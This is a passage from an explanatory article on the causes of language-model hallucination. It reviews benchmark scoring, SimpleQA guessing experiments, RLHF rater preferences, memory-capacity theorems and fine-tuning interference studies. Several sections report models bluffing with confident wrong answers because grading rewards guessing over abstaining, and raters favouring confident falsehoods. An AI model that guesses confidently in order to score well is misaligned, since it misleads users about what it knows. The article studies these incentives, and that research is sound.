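| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | The correct choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | The correct choice or an exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | A correct final answer | None |
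| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | A correct final answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | The correct choice or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Meeting the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | A patch that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A mark out of 10 from a model judge | Partial |

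WildBench is the only exception, and even there an abstention may score lower than a hallucination. Under its marking guide, a response that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, which probably covers "I don't know". A fair response with some issues scores 5 or 6, and the guide lists hallucinations among those issues. WildBench and three of the other benchmarks also use a language model to judge answers. Such judges sometimes accept a long wrong answer, even in mathematics, which further favors bluffing.

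Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well each model's stated confidence matches its success rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the selection leaves out tests that reward caution. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, including one on social bias where the correct answer is often that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues reply that such tests get little attention, quoting Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". By contrast, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

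Even when a benchmark counts abstentions separately, models can end up being compared only on accuracy. OpenAI researchers designed SimpleQA to grade responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, an ideal model would not attempt questions when it is not confident that it knows the answer. But developers often report only the share of correct answers, as Google did when it launched Gemini 3.

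The research institute Epoch AI goes further and asks models to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes its version of the test, which follows each question with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that errors carry no penalty. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, because a cautious model no longer loses points by declining to answer. Most benchmarks also have no penalty for errors, but they don't tell the model this.

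### One model with two error rates

Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on the two OpenAI models compared earlier, so their figures differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's article. They first asked the questions without scoring instructions, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
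|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models are given only the question and errors are not penalized, o4-mini outscores GPT-5-mini by 20.6 points to 16.0 per hundred questions. If each error loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.08 points per error, and GPT-5-mini leads at any higher penalty. A leaderboard that doesn't penalize errors therefore gives the higher rank to the model that makes nearly four times as many of them.

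Both scores at L = 1 are negative, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat both models. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered, below the 50% needed to break even. But it had no information about a penalty, so this does not show that it ignored one.

The instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%, with no change to its parameters, while its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its earlier answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the additional ones right. It had therefore abstained mostly on questions it could not answer, so it must have had some usable signal of which those were.

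The instruction made almost no difference to o4-mini. Even with no information about scoring, it behaved like a model that had been told to guess. Kalai and colleagues describe such models as always being in exam mode.

These results suggest that a model's error rate is an unreliable measure of its stored knowledge, since one sentence in the prompt can make GPT-5-mini's error rate low or high. The experiment did not vary the training, so it does not show why the two models behaved differently when the prompt did not mention scoring.

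### Telling four models the stakes

A question with an open rubric states how the examiner will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such statements to existing benchmarks, and they tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026, in the experiment mentioned earlier. Their article lists the models as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the instructions for the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

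The researchers wanted to know which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple fix for hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. With a closed rubric, the researchers collected one set of answers and scored it at each penalty. With an open rubric, they asked the questions again for each penalty and told the model how much credit an abstention would earn.

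Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the fix and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
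| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, but improves every result in the other columns. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix, even though it cut errors in all four models.

The small gains in the third column come from having the model choose the better of its two answers. The researchers used this method instead of abstention because a model has no reason to abstain when errors carry no penalty. The result shows that a developer can use one set of tools for both kinds of scoring, but it does not show that a model can abstain without lowering its score when only accuracy counts.

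Stating the penalty also improved the scores without the fix. With a one-point penalty for each error, stating it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues report that in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The four models abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them had negative scores without the fix, even though the question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A model that followed the rule and estimated its chances accurately would have answered only when it had a better than 75% chance of being right, so on average more than 75% of its answers would have been right.

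This is a problem for a simple version of the objective account, in which a model is a competent test-taker that guesses because guessing raises its score. A competent test-taker that knew the stakes should stop losing points. The models may have kept a habit of answering from training that never penalized errors, or they may have overestimated their chances of being right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. But the fix worked, which shows that comparing two answers can reveal uncertainty that does not affect a model's behavior when it answers once.

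### How a test score reaches the parameters

A benchmark ranks a finished model without changing its parameters, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, network designs and training methods by the scores that result. If a method reduces errors but also lowers the headline score, as the consistency check did, developers have a reason to drop it. After many such choices, the resulting models tend to guess.

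This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kalai and colleagues document what the benchmarks reward and how one fix would score on them, but not a case in which a company gave up a working fix because of its effect on leaderboard scores.

One widely used form of fine-tuning trains models directly on the same binary grading that most benchmarks use. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase this reward. DeepSeek, among others, has trained reasoning models this way.

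Training of this kind often has the model attempt the same problem several times and then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a model abstains in four of eight attempts, guesses wrongly in three and guesses correctly in one. The average reward is 1/8. The correct guess earns more than that, so training makes that answer more likely, and the abstentions, which earn zero, become less likely. If no attempt succeeds, every reward is zero and nothing changes. An abstention's reward is never above average, so it can never make abstaining more likely.

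A penalty for errors has to be large enough to change a model's behavior. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model training on school mathematics problems kept answering as long as the penalty was below a critical level.

Verifiable rewards work better for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, than for questions about obscure people. It is unclear whether a habit of guessing at hard equations carries over to birthdays. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, keep up with the leading models on other benchmarks but did badly on a new test of hallucination. The article suggests that their developers may have optimised them for benchmark scores. That would fit the claim that scoring teaches models to guess, but poor results on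 one test cannot show how a company trained its model.

### Imitating answers the model does not know

In a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness - Towards TruthGPT", OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that the other form of fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, is a cause of hallucination. Researchers call this form behaviour cloning. The technology news site The Decoder summarised the talk.

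Schulman starts from the premise that a pretrained model already contains something like a network of facts, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to use them. One of his examples is a training question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The pretrained model almost certainly knows this already, so training on the example teaches it to answer questions by stating what it knows, without adding any knowledge.

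Suppose the next example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the film was missing from the pretraining text, the model has no stored fact to use, but training still raises the probability of "Solo" after that question. Part of this increase can come from memorising the pair, but across thousands of such examples it can also come from the model becoming more likely to produce a plausible film title whenever someone asks for one. The human who wrote the answer knew it was true, but the model learns to give a specific answer even when it has no stored fact to support it.

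On this argument, correct training answers can cause hallucination when the model hasn't already learned the facts in them. Checking the answers for accuracy does not help, and the people who write them usually can't tell which facts a particular model has learned. Training is also harmful when the example response is "I don't know" but the model has learned the answer, because it teaches the model to withhold facts it has learned.

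At the time of the talk, developers had begun to train small models on answers from larger ones, as in the Alpaca project. Schulman predicted that this would make the small models hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than the larger models but learn to answer just as confidently.

He proposed adding examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits an error. These would teach the model how to give such responses but not when, because that depends on what the model knows. To teach it when, he recommended reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader can reward it for answering what it knows and abstaining on the rest. Binary grading removes the incentive to abstain because it gives an abstention the same reward as an error.

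This argument supports the view that training objectives cause hallucination, because the training method rewards a specific answer regardless of what the model knows. But it needs testing, because learning unfamiliar facts might instead cause hallucination by disturbing facts already stored in the model's parameters, which would be a storage fault. The Decoder's summary contains no measurements that would distinguish between the two explanations.

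### What raters reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the grader is a reward model trained to predict which of two responses a human rater would choose. If raters prefer confident falsehoods to an honest "I don't know", the assistant will learn to produce them.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters mark down responses that refuse to answer, admit uncertainty or give little information. When raters have to choose between a cautious, accurate response and a confident, slightly wrong one, they often choose the confident one because it seems more complete. In this account, the reward model picks up the raters' preference, and the assistant learns to assert things by default.

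The paper makes a strong causal claim without new measurements. For the choice between cautious and confident responses, it relies on a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues of models that write summaries, a different task from answering factual questions without a source text. Schulman made a similar point while at OpenAI when he said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also noted that raters may lack the information to check a claim, and that choosing between two responses does not record how much better one is.

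More recent evidence concerns models that act as judges. In Kalai and colleagues' review, both WildBench's marking guide and the judges that accept long wrong answers favour a full response over an honest refusal. These cases show that an automatic rater can have this bias, but not how strong it is in companies' reward models, which outsiders rarely see. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning also supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to guess, though a model can become less calibrated without giving more false answers.

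RLHF also reduces some kinds of hallucination, so raters cannot be pushing models towards falsehood in general. Their effect probably depends on what they can check. A rater is likely to recognise a popular conspiracy theory and mark down a response that repeats it. But if one response gives an obscure chemist's date of birth and another admits ignorance, a rater who does not look up the date has little reason to prefer the second.

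### How much blame the benchmarks deserve

Pretrained models make false statements before anyone scores them on a benchmark, so benchmarks cannot be the original cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues agree, and they use scoring only to explain why later training does not remove these statements. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues treat scoring as one of four sources of hallucination, along with gaps and noise in the data, limits on what any program can compute, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

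GPT-5-mini is harder for the account to explain. OpenAI built and released it while binary benchmarks still dominated the leaderboards, yet it abstains on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which somewhat lowers its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also observe that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The incentive to guess may well be strong, but a developer can evidently resist it.

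Differences within a single model family also suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. On a benchmark reported by The Decoder, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Anthropic's Haiku averaged 79.5%, Sonnet 65.6% and Opus 60%. Models from one company presumably face similar scoring pressures, yet the larger ones hallucinate less. Greater knowledge is an obvious explanation, but larger models may also be better at estimating whether an answer is correct, and GPT-5.2 is also a later version.

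A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article about the preprint, *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the whole argument "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations instead of the technology. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and three of the four researchers work or have worked there. But the proof that guessing is the better strategy under binary grading does not depend on who wrote it, and anyone can check how the ten benchmarks award points. The complaint is stronger against the suggestion that better scoring would largely solve the problem. The newsletter's writer doubts this because a model cannot flag a gap in its knowledge that it does not detect, and the negative scores at high penalties support him.

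He also doubts that companies will adopt scoring that makes their products look worse while they compete for customers. Customers might also prefer guessing, since an assistant that declined 63% of questions would be tiresome and some people would rather have a guess they can check. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem because its questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4, and an equally cautious assistant would abstain much less in ordinary use. On these questions, GPT-5-mini's guesses would also have been unhelpful for most purposes, adding about ten errors for each additional right answer. If users do prefer confident answers, the objective account still holds in a modified form, in which commercial pressure rewards guessing instead of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues blame. Changing the benchmarks would then achieve less than they hope.

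Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a practical limitation. People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how serious an error would be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so in conversation. The seriousness of an error also depends on the question. An invented meaning for an acronym is a nuisance, while an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. A benchmark with a closed rubric could test whether a model recognises such differences without being told, but its designers would first have to agree on how bad each error is.

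A developer could instead put a default threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. The preprint suggests stating such targets there, among other places. A single default would suit some questions badly and still leave no room for hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn". The preprint also warns against excessive hedging, such as an assistant announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

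## The case that stored knowledge gets damaged or runs out of room

Scoring does not explain why an assistant lacks answers that were in its training text. The storage account offers two possible reasons: the parameters had too little room for the fact, or later training damaged what the model had learned. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial facts, which let researchers control exactly what a model has to remember.

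### How a network might store a fact

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, so the vector for "Curie" can reflect whether "Marie" or "Pierre" came before it. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately.

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that the feed-forward layers act as a memory. For an incoming vector x, such a layer computes:

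output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

The vectors k and v, called keys and values, are parameters learned in training, and f is a simple function. The product x · k is large when x and k point in similar directions, so an input that matches a key adds a large amount of that key's value to the output. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to certain patterns in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer as a module for retrieving knowledge that typically has four times as many keys as x has numbers.

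Later researchers applied the idea to facts about particular subjects. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) model a fact as a link between a key and a direction. The key is the network's internal representation of a subject, such as Milan, and the direction raises the score of the answer, Italy. They treat the whole network as one memory that stores such links, though real models spread facts over many layers and store part of them in attention.

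In this simplified memory, stored facts can corrupt each other. If the directions for different answers are at right angles, the score of an answer y for a subject x is:

score(y, x) = sum of (key of x · key of s) over all stored subjects s whose answer is y

Suppose that every key has a length of 1 and that Milan is the only Italian city in the memory. When the model looks up Milan, Milan's own entry gives Italy a score of 1. The model then learns that a new place, Bergadena, is in Greece. If the overlap between the two places' keys (their product) is 0.7, looking up Milan now also gives Greece a score of 0.7. A second new Greek place with the same overlap raises this to 1.4, and the model puts Milan in Greece, although the new training examples never mentioned Milan. With an overlap of 0.05, more than twenty new places would be needed to cause the same error.

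A network cannot avoid some overlap between stored subjects, because a space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other, and a model has to store far more subjects than that. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in another kind of memory network. When none of the stored patterns is well separated from the rest, the network returns something close to their average.

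### How much room a model has

Information theory measures facts in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birthday with 365 equally likely dates contains about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that a model can store at most 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a birthday takes up about four parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

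*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two other estimates of how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Lu and colleagues calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. This second estimate implies a much lower capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which may be partly because the amount a model stores depends on how long it trains.

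If 7 billion parameters can hold Wikipedia, a model with hundreds of billions should have room for a great many obscure birthdays. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that little of this room is available for such facts. Developers use training techniques that discourage memorisation, such as stopping early or penalising large parameters, because these help a model deal with text it has not seen. Facts without a pattern also compete with grammar, reasoning and other regularities:

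room for patternless facts ≤ total room − room used for regularities

Models learn regularities first because these help predict nearly every sentence, while one person's birthday helps predict very few. Guo and Li cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times in the training data, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, got about 40% of answers right. A model with 7.2 million parameters got nearly all of the same answers wrong. Both models wrote grammatical profiles with false details. These facts were all in the training data, so they were not missing in the sense of Kalai and colleagues' Theorem 3, and the larger model retained more of them.

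None of these studies measures how much room a commercial model has left for obscure facts. The argument that little room is left is plausible, but it relies on studies of small models and on general theories of learning.

### The cheapest way to remember a list

A doorkeeper who has to recognise 1,000 guests might have room in his notebook for only a few letters per guest. If he writes down each guest's initials, he will admit every guest, but also any stranger who shares a guest's initials. If he writes full names until the notebook is full, he will admit no strangers but turn away many guests. Guo and Li prove a theorem about the corresponding choice for a model with limited memory.

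They assume a very large set of plausible statements and a small list of facts drawn from it at random. In their "closed world", every statement not on the list counts as false, so the model only has to remember which statements were on the list and never has to guess whether an unseen one is true. It gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the statement is a fact. Its memory is the amount of information about the list that its parameters contain, which may be much less than they could hold.

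When facts are a vanishingly small share of the plausible statements, the memory needed to store n facts is approximately:

n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

Here μ_K is the distribution of the scores that the model gives to facts, and μ_N is the distribution of its scores for false statements. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Better separation between facts and falsehoods therefore requires more memory. This kind of result is called a rate-distortion theorem because it gives the least memory that achieves a given level of error.

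The best use of a fixed memory depends on how training penalises errors. Under log loss, which is closely related to the cross-entropy of pretraining, the penalty for giving a statement a score of s is −ln s if it is a fact and −ln(1 − s) if it is false. Guo and Li show that the best solution gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero and the rest the same high score as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of false statements that get the high score is 2⁻ᵇ, or one in eight for 3 bits and one in 1,024 for 10 bits.

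Even if a false statement has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the high score, the model can produce many hallucinations. When asked for the birthday of a person missing from the list, the model has 365 false statements to score, one for each date. If the chances are independent, at least one false statement gets the high score for about 30% of such people. The model then scores a false date as highly as a date it has learned.

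Abstaining when the score is low does not remove these errors, because any threshold that excludes the falsely accepted statements also excludes every fact. A model that optimises for something other than log loss can make a different trade-off, but Guo and Li prove a bound that covers any rule for accepting or rejecting statements. With 3 bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least 12.5% of false statements. By their formula, it could lower this to about 0.4% by rejecting half of the facts. To accept no false statements, it would have to reject everything or have a memory that grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

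They tested the log-loss result on two-layer transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters. The networks had to distinguish 15,145 "real" strings, each made of 15 random letters, from all other strings of that length. An exact list would take about 58 bits per string, and the networks stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, so even the largest had far too little memory. As the theorem predicts, some false strings scored as high as the real ones. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The results fit the theorem less well when errors on the real strings carried little weight in training, because both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at the predicted values.

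Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They added a small number of new parameters and trained only those. The twelve runs used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. The added parameters stored an average of between 0.17 and 0.27 bits each, about a tenth as much as those in the small networks, so a parameter count can greatly overstate the memory a model uses for a set of facts.

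### Whether optimal errors are a malfunction

Guo and Li present hallucination as the best response to limited capacity. The doorkeeper who writes down initials is likewise making good use of a small notebook. If Guo and Li are right, a hallucinating model's memory is working as well as its size allows, and "damage" or "malfunction" is the wrong description.

Their result still supports the storage account, because more memory per fact lowers the number of false statements that a model accepts under the same training objective. With memory fixed, a change of scoring can only trade false answers for rejected facts, as in the example of 12.5% and 0.4%. That trade can be very good for someone who cares mainly about avoiding falsehoods, so the theorem also supports the objective account. The objective determines which combination of errors the model ends up with, among those its memory allows.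 In the small networks, giving more weight to recognising facts led to a sharp rise in accepted falsehoods.

The setting differs from ordinary training in ways that limit the conclusion. At every step, the networks saw new false strings labelled as false, whereas pretraining text has no such labels. They also classified statements they were given, while a chatbot has to produce an answer. Because the facts were selected at random, the networks could not use patterns to infer them, so the theorem is a better model of ISBNs and birthdays than of capitals or careers. It shows that a shortage of memory would be enough to cause confident false answers, even in a model free to decline, but not that today's largest models are short of memory for the facts they get wrong.

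### Forgetting caused by new facts

Damage is easier to demonstrate than a shortage of room, because researchers can test a model before and after the training that supposedly causes the damage. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned on facts they had not already learned began to make mistakes on questions they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, reproduced this finding and looked for its cause.

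They took questions from a set based on Wikipedia facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book was written in. To find out what a model knew, they asked it each question 20 times, each time after three different example questions. They classed a fact as known if the model was consistently right and unknown if it was never right, and left out everything in between. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts held out of training.

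The main results are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, and it stopped falling once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts alone, its accuracy on the held-out facts remained stable. They found the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points.

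They also tried two remedies, which the table compares with ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model.

| Training | Accuracy on newly taught facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All parameters, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
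| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented nearly all of the forgetting, and the model still learned the question format. This is consistent with facts being stored in the feed-forward layers, but the model also learned almost none of the new facts, so the result does not show whether attention layers could learn new facts without harming old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller groups of parameters, forgetting increased with the number of new facts learned, whichever group they trained. In the larger models, training all of the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, and they had to train only one component of attention to prevent it.

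Self-distillation allows a model to learn new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy. They then train it on all 16,000 facts, adding a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the copy:

loss = prediction loss + λ × distance from the copy's probabilities

With λ set to 1, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Methods that instead limit changes to the parameters did much worse, leaving accuracy between 80% and 83%. The penalty seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of competing answers. In a separate test with 10,000 invented places, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

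Real fine-tuning data contains fewer bare facts than the data in these experiments, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. But because accuracy with ordinary training had risen before it fell, it ended only 2.6 points below where it started, or about six of the 229 test questions. Forgetting in the main experiment, where half of the examples taught an unknown fact, is probably much greater than in most assistants.

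### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible reasons why learning new facts harms a model's recall of old ones. If the cause is behaviour cloning, which Schulman described as teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, any unknown facts should do similar harm. If the model is running out of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly. If the cause is interference, new facts should mainly harm recall of old facts about subjects with similar representations.

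To test these predictions against each other, they taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had names made from parts of real place names, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1 million, and the model learned all of them each time. Learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, compared with only about 4 points for a million random identifiers.

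In a further experiment with 10,000 new facts, the researchers replaced one or two parts of each invented name-like string with random tokens. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the new names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Type of new name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
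|---|---|---|
| Recombined parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One part replaced by random tokens | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two parts replaced by random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The more the new names resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference. The model still lost 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and 4 points with a million random identifiers.

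The model's internal representations of known places also shifted during training. Kaplan and colleagues measured a shift of about 5% while the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at about 5% with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. Self-distillation kept it near 5% even with name-like places.

This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting, but weaker evidence against the alternatives. A habit of answering may apply to some kinds of questions more than others. The model might learn to give arbitrary countries for unfamiliar place names and carry this over to real cities, while treating names that begin with "Loc_" as a separate case. That would also produce more forgetting for names that look more like cities. The tests also measured only whether the model got known facts right, not whether training made it less likely to abstain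 on questions it could not answer, which was Schulman's main concern.

The capacity test shows that lack of room did not cause this forgetting, but it also has a limitation, which is that it does not show that pretraining had room for every fact in its text. With about 200 possible countries, each new fact contains fewer than 8 bits, so a million of them take up about 8 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 3 billion bits, so the new facts would fill less than 1% of its capacity, even with a generous allowance for storing the names. If pretraining had already filled that capacity, random identifiers should still have displaced something, but they displaced little.

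To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues extend the simple memory described earlier. They approximate the probability of forgetting a fact as:

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d)))

Here g is a decreasing function, and m is the margin by which the right answer originally beat its closest rival. The learning rate η is the size of each training step, and d is the number of dimensions. S is the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap between their keys and the old fact's key. A fact held by a small margin should therefore be easier to lose. This agrees with their results, in which accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that the small Qwen model got right under some prompts but not others.

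If the similarities in the table are the overlaps, the formula does not fit all of the results. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an S of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Another measure of overlap might remove the discrepancy. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed, but the representations moved in the experiments. It assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, but some of the invented places shared countries. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative and use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

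### Which hallucinations this explains

Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They distinguish these errors from those caused by gaps in pretraining. Their findings therefore do not apply to facts the model never learned, such as someone's birthday, and cannot explain why pretrained models make false statements before any fine-tuning.

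Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that when a model gets a fact wrong after fine-tuning, the fact may still be encoded, and interference may have disrupted only the model's recall. One of their results suggests that recall can suffer even without new facts. The small Qwen model held some facts so weakly that it never gave them as its first choice during the initial classification. It got about 15 to 17% of these right at the start of fine-tuning, but only 4 to 5% after training on well-known facts alone. Training that also included unknown facts left it at about 14%. The researchers suggest that practising well-known facts may have made weakly held ones harder to retrieve.

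Interference could also occur during pretraining, when a model learns about millions of people, places and publications with similar names. That would help explain invented references. But pretraining mixes old and new facts and repeats many of them, so the model has chances to relearn facts that interference has damaged. It doesn't get those chances when fine-tuning introduces thousands of new facts at once. The experiments all begin with a finished pretrained model, so they don't measure how much interference remains after pretraining.

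## The case that models misjudge what they know

Damage to stored knowledge and limited storage capacity do not explain why an assistant that lacks a fact answers instead of declining. According to the recognition account, the model's check on whether it has the fact fails, though its stored knowledge may be undamaged.

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who examine a network's internal activity while it processes a question. They have found signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing those signals can sometimes make a model answer or decline. It is less clear how much models rely on these signals in ordinary use.

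### Features and interventions

A feature is a direction in the space of a transformer's vectors that represents a concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature is. Single neurons are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

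A feature that is active whenever a model declines might merely accompany the decision. To find out whether it has any influence, researchers intervene, which means that they change the feature's activity while the model runs and see whether the output changes. In the simplest intervention, called steering, they replace a vector x with:

x + αd

Here d is the direction of the feature and α is the strength of the intervention. A positive α promotes the feature and a negative one inhibits it.

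### A default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a 30-million-feature stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next token. They then tested the graph's predictions by intervening on Haiku itself.

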